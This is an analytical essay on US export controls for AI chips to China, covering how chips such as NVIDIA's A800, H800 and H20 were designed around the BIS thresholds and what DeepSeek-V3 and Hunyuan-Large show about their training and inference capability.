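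The technical case for leaving the RTX 4090 unrestricted is strongest for the largest models. A laboratory training a model the size of GPT-3 would have found the cards slow and awkward to use, as the example above suggests. If BIS mainly wanted to hold back training on that scale, it lost relatively little by not restricting them.

BIS also kept some control over large purchases. The supercomputer rule applied to chips in entry 3A991.p, which included the RTX 4090 because the card is far above the entry's 8-TOPS limit. The card performs 82.6 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so 2,422 of them reach the rule's 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops, whereas it takes more than 10,000 A100s to do so. An exporter therefore needed a licence if it knew that a Chinese buyer was putting 2,422 RTX 4090s in one sufficiently compact site. But the requirement depended on that knowledge, and a buyer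 could divide the order among several dealers.

### What the exemption left uncontrolled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, set out aims that went well beyond holding back the training of huge models. Many programs for military radar or surveillance use models that fit on one card. A police force can run facial recognition on video by splitting the cameras among separate computers that exchange almost no data. A limit on links between GPUs does little to hinder this kind of work.

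Researchers also do many small experiments before a large training run. A Chinese laboratory could test ideas on RTX 4090s and save its scarce A100s for the final model. The 4090's low price made this easier, especially for universities and young companies.

The transfer condition also exempted products outside the consumer market. The L40S is a data-center card that NVIDIA sold for AI, and it scored even higher than the RTX 4090. BIS could have restricted it without affecting gamers, but a server card without NVLink fell below the link-speed limit, just as a gaming card did.

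BIS could have made that distinction directly, by asking whether a company designed or marketed a product for data centers. It took this approach in 2023 for chips below 4,800. Tom's Hardware reported that BIS would look at a card's physical characteristics as well as its name. A slim gaming card with a blower fan, or with a heatsink that relies on a server's own fans, could count as a data-center product. A workshop can change a cooler without touching the chip, so this test would have been easier to get around than a limit on the chip's processing performance.

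The evidence supports leaving ordinary gaming cards uncontrolled in 2022 if the aim was to slow the training of the largest models. It gives much less support for leaving the L40S uncontrolled, or for treating an RTX 4090 as harmless in military and surveillance systems. In October 2023, BIS removed the transfer-rate condition, which brought the RTX 4090 under the controls, and NVIDIA (2023) listed the card among the products that now needed a licence.

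However, BIS treated it less strictly than an H100. It created an exception for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities", which also covered some less powerful data-center chips. A company that wanted to send an eligible product to China could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a full licence. The exception did not cover sales to military users. The 2022 rule had no such exception, and companies could sell a card that outscored the A100 to an ordinary Chinese buyer without notifying BIS.

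## Chips redesigned to pass, and what they could still train

Every company known to have redesigned a chip to avoid 3A090 slowed the chip's links to other chips and left its 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic unchanged.

| Chip | Links to other chips, before (GB/s) | After (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total after (GB/s) | Processing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A800 (from the A100) | 600 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 4,992 |
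| NVIDIA H800 (from the H100) | 900 | 400 | 128 | 528 | 15,824 |
| Intel Gaudi 2, China version† | 600 | 525 | 64 | 589 | 6,920 |
| Biren BR100† | 512 | 448 | 128 | 576 | 16,384 |

A dagger marks a redesign whose link speeds rest on press reports.

### NVIDIA's A800

The A800 became public in November 2022, about a month after the rule. NVIDIA told Reuters, in a statement carried by the Express Tribune, that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter. If that meant the calendar quarter, production began before BIS released the rule, though NVIDIA already knew from the government's letter of 26 August which two quantities mattered. It also said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. That assurance was necessary because 3A090 also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

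Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a server maker's product guide, calls the speed of NVLink the "only difference" between the A800 and the A100. The guide's arithmetic and memory figures for the A800 match NVIDIA's for the 80-gigabyte A100. The drop in NVLink speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second is equivalent to losing four of the A100's twelve connections. Losing two would have been enough to get under the threshold, and it is unclear why NVIDIA went further.

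Chinese manufacturers adopted the chip quickly. ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* relays a Reuters report that the server makers Inspur and H3C already had A800 products. One of the servers on sale had earlier been advertised with the A100.

Some press reports said that the A800 ran at 70 percent of the A100's speed. That figure is close to the ratio of the two link speeds, 67 percent, and is very unlikely to describe training. Suppose an A100 spends a fraction f of its time waiting for NVLink. The A800 needs 1.5 times as long for that part and the same time for everything else, so the whole job takes 1 + 0.5f times as long. For the A800 to run at 70 percent of the A100's speed, the job would have to take 1.43 times as long, so f would have to be 86 percent. In the earlier example of eight A100s sharing a GPT-3-sized layer, f was 9 percent, and the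 A800 would run at about 96 percent of the A100's speed. The two chips are equally fast on a job that fits on one GPU.

Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 was a significant downgrade for data centers that rely on thousands of chips. Its slower links between GPUs did matter for large models, which developers often split among the GPUs in a server. But data bound for another server leaves through PCIe, which NVIDIA did not slow, so the handicap did not grow in proportion to the size of the data center.

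### NVIDIA's H800

The H800 followed in March 2023 and lost more of its link speed. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses. Its NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. They call the reduction significant and a challenge for demanding work.

In the eight-chip example, H100s running at half their peak speed finish the layer's arithmetic in 1.9 milliseconds and the transfers in 0.4. H800s take just as long on the arithmetic but 0.9 milliseconds on the transfers, so the forward pass takes about 22 percent longer. Over a whole training step the difference is roughly 15 percent, or less if the software transfers data while the chips calculate. The corresponding figures for the A800 were 5 and 3 percent. The H800 loses more because its arithmetic is three times as fast as the A800's,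 but its links are no faster.

NVIDIA also removed most of the H800's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic. According to the reseller Integral System, the plug-in card version of the H100 performs up to 51 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the H800 card performs 0.8 trillion. Both cards perform 48 trillion 32-bit operations per second and have the same memory.

The cut to the H800's 64-bit speed made no difference under 3A090. A speed of 51 teraFLOPS at 64 bits gives a score of only 3,264, and the slower links already kept the H800 below the transfer limit. The more likely reason for the cut is the separate control on supercomputers, which set limits of 100 petaflops at 64 bits and 200 at 32. It takes 1,961 H100 cards to reach the 64-bit limit, while H800 cards reach the 32-bit limit first, at 4,167 cards. A compact cluster of 2,048 cards would therefore have qualified as a supercomputer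 with H100s but not with H800s, assuming that BIS counted ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rather than the faster TF32 format.

Exact sales figures are not public. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an October 2023 article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China.

### Intel and Biren

Intel brought a version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator to China in July 2023, reportedly with 21 network ports instead of 24. Each port carries 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction, so 21 ports carry 525 in total. PCIe raises the figure to 589, just under the limit of 600, and one more port would raise it to 614. Twenty-one is therefore the largest number of ports that passes if PCIe counts toward the limit. This supports the report, and Intel seems to have read "all inputs and outputs" as a sum that includes PCIe.

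A second Intel product, the Max 1450, is reportedly a version of the Max 1550 GPU with slower links, but the reports don't give their speed. The Max 1550 has 16 links of about 53 gigabytes per second each. Intel could have kept at most eight of them, because nine links plus a PCIe connection of 128 gigabytes per second would slightly exceed the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second.

Biren, a chip designer in Shanghai, had to respond to the American rule because it relied on a factory in Taiwan that used American equipment. In October 2022, according to press reports, the company lowered the published transfer rate of its BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, a difference that matches the speed of one of the chip's eight links. Biren had brought one of China's most powerful designs below the transfer-rate limit by giving up an eighth of its link speed. The BR100's advertised arithmetic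 performance gives it a score of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's.

The adjustment protected Biren for a year at most. In October 2023, BIS put Biren, its competitor Moore Threads and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, its list of restricted organisations. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) counts 13 entities in all and says the listing covered foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Tom's Hardware expected both companies to lose access to advanced manufacturing. A chip's link speed no longer determined whether a foreign factory could make it for Biren.

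### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

The best public evidence of what these chips could do is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 GPUs, with eight in each server, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final training that made it a useful assistant took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, excluding all earlier research and experiments.

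In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed every other open model of the time and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models. It trailed those two on factual questions in English. A Chinese company had thus come close to the 2024 frontier with a chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

V3 is also a demanding test of slow links because it is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that reduces arithmetic but increases traffic between chips. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek's engineers found that sending V3's tokens to and from their experts would take about as long as the arithmetic.

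### How DeepSeek worked around the links

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on NVLink. Zhao and colleagues say it avoided this method because the H800's NVLink speed is limited. DeepSeek instead divided the model's layers into 16 stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

Without tensor parallelism, each GPU has to hold larger pieces of the layers it works on, so memory becomes scarce. DeepSeek saved GPU memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by storing others as 8-bit numbers. It also kept a running average of the weights in the servers' main memory instead of GPU memory. DeepSeek uses tensor parallelism when the finished model answers users, but only for the attention blocks and across groups of four GPUs.

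The engineers also limited how many servers each token could go to. Each expert layer has 256 experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Without a limit, the eight chosen experts could be spread across all eight servers, so DeepSeek capped the number of servers at four. A GPU sends the token once to each of those servers over the network, and a GPU there forwards it over NVLink to the chosen experts.

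Limiting each token to four servers instead of eight halves the maximum network traffic it can cause. Suppose each GPU handles 4,096 tokens of 7,168 numbers each, and each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Each network card carries about 40 gigabytes per second in practice. The traffic for one layer then takes about 9 milliseconds in the forward pass with four servers per token, and would take about 18 with eight.

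The bottleneck behind this restriction was the network cards, whose speed 3A090 did not limit, so the export rule alone does not explain it. DeepSeek calculated that the H800's NVLink could forward each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without holding up the network. That makes about 13 experts across four servers, and V3 uses eight, so NVLink had capacity to spare. A developer with H100s and the same network cards would have had much the same reason to limit the number of servers each token was sent to.

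The remaining traffic still took about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek ran the two at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch on its forward pass with another on its backward pass. While the GPUs calculate for one batch, the network carries tokens for the other. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the communication overlaps with computation this way. The method requires two copies of the weights, and the chips still sit idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step while the pipeline fills and empties.

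The H800 handles this traffic with the same processing blocks that do its arithmetic. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the chip's 132 blocks to forward tokens between the network and NVLink, copy data between buffers and add up results from the experts. This leaves the matrix-multiplying circuits in those 20 blocks unused. The engineers also wrote some of the communication software in PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips, to keep it from interfering with calculations in the other 112.

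Zhao and colleagues developed a more compact number format to shrink the traffic further, and it preserved accuracy well in tests on small models. They did not use it because converting numbers into the format and back could add 50 to 100 percent to the communication time.

### What the workarounds cost

Setting aside 20 of the H800's 132 blocks for communication gives up 15 percent of its arithmetic capacity. If an H100 needed none of those blocks for communication, using H100s would have saved DeepSeek at most about 420,000 GPU-hours, worth $850,000 at its assumed price. The true saving would have been smaller because an H100 cluster also has to pass data between fast NVLink and a slower network. With only 112 blocks computing, an H800 still has a processing score of about 13,400, nearly three times the threshold.

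Zhao and colleagues measured the whole system's speed at a respectable 432 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 43.7 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. That percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because V3 did most of its multiplication on 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. No one has published a training run of the same model on H100s, so the exact loss of speed from the H800's slower links is unknown.

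The largest cost was probably the engineers' time, which the $5.576 million does not include. DeepSeek tested its methods on smaller models first and wrote much of the communication software itself. Few companies had people who could do this in 2023. DeepSeek later published both DualPipe and its software for expert traffic, so any other owner of H800s could use them without repeating the work.

Some of DeepSeek's engineering work was unrelated to the export rule. It had to correct for rounding errors in 8-bit training because NVIDIA's chips of that generation, including the H100, keep only about 14 bits of precision in their running totals.

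The number of chips may have been a tighter constraint than the links between them. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. They do not say which constraints, but the end of legal H800 sales in late 2023 is the obvious candidate, and the supercomputer control is another.

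### Doubts about DeepSeek's chips

Several people in the American AI industry have questioned whether DeepSeek relied on H800s alone. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said, without offering documents, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought legally.

DeepSeek's published figures are at least consistent with one another. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens requires 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is 386 trillion operations per second on each chip. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion, counting operations the same way, in a paper published five months after the technical report. If the main run had used far more computing power than DeepSeek disclosed, the company would have had to adjust several separate figures to match.

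The agreement cannot show whether DeepSeek trained on H800s or H100s, because both chips perform 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed. The software's design is better evidence. DeepSeek planned V3's traffic around an NVLink that delivers 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, well under half of the H100's nominal 450, and gave up tensor parallelism because of the slower link. It would have had little reason to do either if it had secretly been training on H100s.

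DeepSeek could still have used other chips for experiments or for related models. V3's final training drew on the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which had its own costs. If DeepSeek had a large hidden stock of H100s, V3 would be a poor guide to what a Chinese company can achieve on a small budget. The stock would matter less for judging the transfer-rate condition, because that judgment depends on whether 2,048 H800s can complete such a run in two months. That is entirely plausible given the chip's known speed and the published methods.

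### Whether the condition failed or was too loose

Patel and colleagues considered the condition a loophole that let a company reduce the transfer rate slightly and keep "near identical performance in actual AI applications". Fortune (2023) likewise described the A800 and H800 as the products of a clever tweak and a new label. The sales record supports them, because for nearly a year NVIDIA legally sold China large numbers of chips with the same arithmetic speed as those BIS had meant to withhold. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were at most about 1 percent of the total sold.

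"Near identical" fits the A800 better than the H800, though. A 15 percent loss on a common way of training is a real handicap, and DeepSeek avoided it only by designing its model and software around the chip. The handicap would also have grown with later chips. To stay below 600 gigabytes per second, NVIDIA cut the A800's NVLink speed by a third and the H800's by more than half. Its GB200 system links GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 1,800 in total. For a Chinese version with the H800's PCIe connection, NVIDIA would have had to cut that speed by at least 74 percent.

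Zhao and colleagues estimate that when a model like V3 answers users, the traffic between experts limits output to about 67 tokens per second for each user if the network cards carry 50 gigabytes per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be around 1,200. Both numbers are theoretical, but they suggest that a lasting restriction on link speed could have hurt Chinese companies more in running large models than in training them.

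BIS could also have set the limit much lower without restricting gaming cards, whose PCIe connections carry about 64 gigabytes per second. At a limit of 300 gigabytes per second, an H800 could have kept only three NVLink connections, with a combined 75 gigabytes per second in each direction. Its forward pass in the eight-chip example would then have taken 86 percent longer than an H100's. By DeepSeek's reasoning, NVLink could have forwarded each token to only 1.2 experts per server. V3 needs two, so forwarding would have become the bottleneck. DeepSeek ran this traffic during the arithmetic, and the two already took equally long, so slower traffic would have lengthened training.

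The H800 is therefore stronger evidence that the 600 GB/s limit was too high than that limiting link speed was a mistake. A lower limit would have made training on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 slower and more awkward. But it would not have affected models that fit on a single GPU, and BIS would still have relied on a quantity that manufacturers could adjust in finished chips within weeks.

### The revised thresholds of October 2023

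In its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and wrote that some chips outside the 2022 controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS did not name the chips, but CSET connects the finding with those NVIDIA had designed for China to stay below the link-speed limit. BIS cited open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, but published no measurements.

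The limit on total processing performance (TPP) stayed at 4,800. The A800 and H800 had passed the earlier test only because of their slower links, so the new rule covered both. Rhodium Group concluded that Gaudi 2 appeared to be banned as well. Lenovo withdrew its A800 products on 26 October, nine days after BIS announced the rule.

BIS added its limits on performance density to catch groups of smaller chips. Performance density is TPP per square millimeter of logic made with a modern manufacturing process. The area includes the small memories built into the processor but not the separate memory stacks beside it.

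| TPP of a data-center chip | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |

The last row applies only to chips below 4,800, since those above it need a licence anyway. Notification is the same 25-day procedure that applies to the RTX 4090.

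The 5.92 limit again seems to come from the A100. That chip's die covers about 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04, just 2 percent above the limit.

If a designer divided an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and would have easily passed the 2022 processing test. But its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a licence under the revised rule. Four equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,248, below every limit in the table. CSET points out that the designer could not mount all four on one circuit board, because BIS adds up the performance of everything on the board. A buyer could still install them on separate boards.

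The density test also caught chips that few people had considered dangerous. NVIDIA's L4, a small data-center card, has a TPP of about 1,940, under half the main limit. But its die is so compact that its density is about 6.6, so it needs a licence. Patel and colleagues were surprised because they thought even supporters of strict controls had not asked for a limit that low.

Patel and colleagues also thought that NVIDIA could not design another high-performance chip for China under these limits. Rhodium Group summed up the message to chip designers as "The rules will catch up." However, slowing an A100 by 4 percent would still move it from the licence requirement to notification, with a TPP of about 4,790 and a density of 5.80. The H100 is so far above the limit that NVIDIA had to remove more than two thirds of its arithmetic performance to get below a TPP of 4,800, as it did in the H20.

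## How well the score identifies chips that matter for AI

The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China after the October 2023 revision, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a processing score of 2,368. The H100 scores 15,824. By this measure, a Chinese company would need almost seven H20s to replace one H100. That is about right for training a large model. For inference, though, one H20 is about 20 percent faster than one H100, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

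The think tank took the 20 percent figure from SemiAnalysis, which published it in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, so it must be an estimate based on the chip's specifications. A short calculation gives nearly the same result.

### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read every weight used for each one. Suppose a model has 32 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 64 gigabytes. Each token then takes 64 billion operations, two per weight. KubeDojo's *GPU Memory Hierarchy and Bandwidth Math for LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes per second, and the usual figure for the H20 is 4,000.

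| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.06 ms | 0.43 ms |
| Reading the weights once | 19.1 ms | 16.0 ms |
| Top speed for one user | 52 tokens/s | 62 tokens/s |
| Arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt | 0.13 s | 0.86 s |

The H100 finishes the arithmetic in a third of one percent of the time it needs to read the weights from memory, so making its arithmetic ten times as fast would hardly speed up the answer. The H20 answers 19 percent faster than the H100 because its memory is 19 percent faster.

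The last row shows the opposite result for reading a prompt. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads the weights once and uses them for all 2,000 tokens. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit, and the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100, which matches the ratio of their scores. For one user with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the H20 is still about 8 percent faster overall. For a 100-token summary of a 20,000-token document, the H100 finishes in less than a third of the H20's time.

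Serving several users at once also favors the H100, because the chip then reads the weights once to produce a token for every user. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at 37 users and the H100 at 295. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 users, and the H100 is faster beyond that.

However, that comparison leaves out the KV cache, the data a chip stores for each conversation so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for every new token. If each conversation needs 2 gigabytes, an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for the model and 8 users, while an H20 with 96 gigabytes has room for 16. Each chip then takes about 24 milliseconds per round, so the H20 produces twice as many tokens. This example favors the H20 because the model nearly fills the H100. With the weights stored in 8 bits,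 the H100 could serve 24 users and the H20 32, and the H20 would produce only a third more tokens.

So the 20 percent figure describes a chip writing long answers for a fairly small number of users, and it would be wrong for a service that mostly reads long documents. No single number could rank the two chips for both uses. The 2022 score covers only compute, while *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the limits on such systems, also lists bandwidth, synchronization and capacity in its subtitle.

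The gap between the score and the speed of text generation also tends to grow. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs released since the mid-2000s and found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and speed doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, in five years arithmetic becomes eleven times as fast and memory less than three times as fast.

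### The orders for H20s

When BIS wrote the 2022 rule, it could reasonably treat inference as less sensitive than training. The Institute for Progress argues that this has changed. Developers now use inference to write training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Reasoning models also generate long chains of text before they answer. A chip that is good at inference therefore helps a developer build its next model as well as serve its customers.

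The Institute was writing about reported orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent worth at least $16 billion, enough to buy 1.33 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each. Those chips' combined score equals that of about 200,000 H100s, the number of GPUs then in xAI's Colossus, which the Institute called the largest computing cluster in the world. But their combined memory bandwidth is eight times that of 200,000 H100s, so the score could have understated the orders' value for generating text by up to a factor of eight.

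The H20 needed no licence under the performance limits. Its score was just below 2,400, one of the notification limits BIS set in October 2023. Its NVLink connections run at the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, but the original 2022 rule would not have restricted it either, because that rule exempted any chip scoring below 4,800.

The Institute instead argued that the sales broke the separate rule on supercomputers, which applies at 200 petaFLOPS of 32-bit arithmetic. It counted the H20's 74 teraFLOPS in the TF32 format, so the rule would apply at about 2,700 chips. On the narrower and more likely reading, only the chip's 44 teraFLOPS of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic count, and the rule would apply at 4,546 chips. The three buyers would still have had to spread their chips over almost 300 separate sites to stay below the limit, so the Institute's conclusion holds on either reading.

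Shortly after the paper appeared, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had already told it H20 exports needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government had begun to use memory bandwidth as a test, though only in a letter to one company. In July 2025 it let H20 sales resume under licence.

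### Training on a low-scoring chip

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024, is the main public example of a large model trained on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) treats it as proof that hardware thresholds are futile. Tencent's description of the project names the H20. The paper also examines the published training code for features that only certain GPUs support. The code uses a communication library that works only with NVIDIA chips, a 16-bit format that NVIDIA introduced with the A100's generation, and a form of direct transfer between GPUs that NVIDIA reserves for data-center products. These features rule out AMD's chips, the V100 and gaming cards, but not the A100 or H100. The only evidence that Tencent used H20s is therefore its own description. The Institute for Progress also notes that the instructions published with the code cover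 only fine-tuning, the last and much smaller part of training.

If Tencent did use H20s throughout, the score was still a good guide to the resources that training required. The model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, finishing in 60 days would take about 11,400 H20s or 1,700 H100s. The H20s would cost about $137 million at the Institute's price. The H100s would cost that much only at $80,000 each, far more than they normally sold for. Tencent could still train the model on a low-scoring chip, but it would have needed several times as many chips, and several times as much electricity and space, as with H100s.

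Gupta and colleagues put more weight on software. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic and a Microsoft library that divides the weights, gradients and other training state among all the GPUs so that none has to hold a full copy. Such methods get more out of both weak and strong chips, so they do little to change how an H20 ranks against an H100, but they let a buyer train a better model on chips with a given score. BIS can hope that a fixed threshold will keep Chinese laboratories behind American ones, but the threshold cannot cap how good Chinese models become.

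The researchers make a better argument about memory size. A developer whose model doesn't fit on one chip has to split it across several and accept the overhead of moving data between them, so an H20 with 96 gigabytes can be more convenient than an 80-gigabyte H100 and far more convenient than a 40-gigabyte A100. But the researchers also describe the H20 as offering three quarters of the H100's performance. The H20 does arithmetic at 15 percent of the H100's speed and its memory is 19 percent faster, and it is hard to find a common task for which three quarters fairly summarizes both differences.

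### Price, software and speed in practice

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how far the rules held China back, using the revised form of the score, total processing performance (TPP). NVIDIA's best chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. After the US government agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved customers, the gap fell to 3.54 times. They noted that the same gap had existed under the 2022 rule, because the H800, the best chip China could buy under that rule, has the same arithmetic speed as the H200.

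| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000† |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141† | 4,800† |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 288† | 8,000† |

A dagger marks a commonly quoted specification. The B300's score is 23.6 times the H20's, but its memory bandwidth is only twice as high. The H100 and H200 have identical scores, although the H200 can generate text over 40 percent faster. The Institute for Progress describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, with six stacks of a newer type instead of five.

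A company with enough money and electricity can also make up for a low score by buying more chips, though this costs more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as an H20 and 2.57 times as much as an H200.

Peak speed is also an optimistic figure. NVIDIA calculates it at the boost clock, which the chip can hold only for a short time before it draws too much power and overheats. This has little effect on comparisons between two NVIDIA chips, since the same optimism applies to both, but it matters more when comparing chips from different companies. Huawei's Ascend 910C is usually listed at about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 12,480, or 79 percent of the H100's. Its memory is nearly as fast as the H100's. Yet the Institute for Progress cites reports that the chip achieves only around 60 percent of the H100's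 performance at inference. Less mature software, which the score doesn't measure, is a likely cause.

Software can make an existing chip more useful for training AI without changing its score. NVIDIA's drivers stop RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly with each other, so the data has to pass through the computer's main memory. According to Gupta and colleagues, the start-up Tiny Corp released a modified driver in June 2024 that removes this restriction.

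### A search for chips that comply

If BIS limits a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory, a designer should be able to build a compliant chip that generates text better than a restricted one. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) tested this in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*. They identified the chip features that the rules restrict, then searched through many possible compliant designs and compared their performance on language-model inference with a restricted chip's.

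The best compliant designs were 4 percent faster at processing prompts and 27 percent faster at generating text. This difference is consistent with the earlier calculation. Processing a prompt depends on arithmetic, which the rules limit, so even careful design gains very little. Generating text depends on memory instead. These results were calculated for chips that nobody has made, and a real manufacturer would face costs and delays that a design search can ignore. However, the H20, a real chip, has an advantage of similar size.

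Ning and Wentzlaff then examined how well different measures predict performance. Chips with the same theoretical compute can differ widely in how fast they run a model, and the wider this spread, the less well the measure predicts speed. Combining theoretical compute with limits on a chip's architecture made the spread up to 42.4 times narrower.

An example shows how a reduction of that order can arise. A group of chips that all score 4,790, with memory speeds from 1,000 to 4,000 gigabytes per second, would generate between 16 and 62 tokens per second with the 64-gigabyte model, a range of about 47. If a regulator also specified memory speeds between 3,800 and 4,000 gigabytes per second, the range would shrink to about 3 tokens per second, 15 times narrower. The 42.4 figure is the best case Ning and Wentzlaff found, and it applies to the inference tasks they modeled.

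They propose that regulators start from a chip's architecture. Regulators could define a data-center chip by its physical features instead of by whether a company designed or marketed it for data centers, the test BIS has relied on since 2023. They could also define a gaming chip that is inherently poor at AI, so that companies could sell it anywhere. Ning's dissertation, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), adds that the present rules seem counterintuitive to chip designers and that better rules would do less unintended harm to the industry.

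The idea also has drawbacks. If gaming chips had to be bad at AI, NVIDIA might no longer be able to use one die design for both the RTX 4090 and the L40, and universities and hobbyists who run models on gaming cards would be worse off. Some architectural features, such as the size of internal memories or the layout of the matrix blocks, are harder for an exporter to look up than a chip's advertised speed. A detailed description would also become outdated, because regulators would base it on how today's language models use a chip, and developers may need different features in five years.

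The Institute for Progress has suggested two simpler rules. BIS could add memory bandwidth to its existing limits, or it could restrict every data-center chip that comes in the same package as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) if that memory would be restricted when sold separately. In December 2024, BIS began to control HBM sold separately, so a Chinese company could not freely buy the memory stacks but could buy an H20 with the stacks attached. The Institute thought the first option would be easier to adjust and the second easier to write because the definitions already exist.

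### Four-bit numbers

The score weights each operation by its bit length. For years this worked because halving the bit length doubled a chip's speed, which left the score unchanged. NVIDIA's chips since 2024 also have fast modes for 4-bit numbers. Whether the weighting still compares precisions fairly depends on the chip and on what its owner can do with 4-bit numbers.

The B300 departs from the earlier pattern because its score is higher at 4 bits than at 8 or 16. At 4 bits it performs 14,000 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 56,000. At 16 bits it performs about 2,250 trillion, and at 8 bits twice that, and both rates give a score of 36,000. Exporters must use the highest result, so the 4-bit mode raises the official score by more than half, though it doesn't help a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits. For that developer, the B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H200,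 rather than the 3.54 times that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated from TPP.

For an owner who can use 4-bit numbers, the weighting errs in the other direction and understates the chip's usefulness. A chip scoring just below 4,800 can perform nearly 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or nearly 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If a model works almost as well with 4-bit numbers, the chip can do close to four times as much useful work under the same limit. A company that wanted to sell inference chips to China could exploit this by building chips with fast 4-bit circuits and little else.

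A limit on memory bandwidth would loosen for the same reason. At 4 bits per weight, the 32-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes instead of 64, so an H20 can read it 250 times a second. Such loosening probably won't go on forever because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, numbers cannot keep getting shorter. They also criticize NVIDIA's accounts of its progress for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones.

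The new formats also create a small ambiguity about how many bits to count per number. In NVIDIA's version, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings storage to about 4.5 bits per number. Counting the scale factor would raise the B300's score from 56,000 to 63,000. Both scores are far above every limit, but the choice could affect whether a smaller chip exceeds one.

### What a simple number is good for

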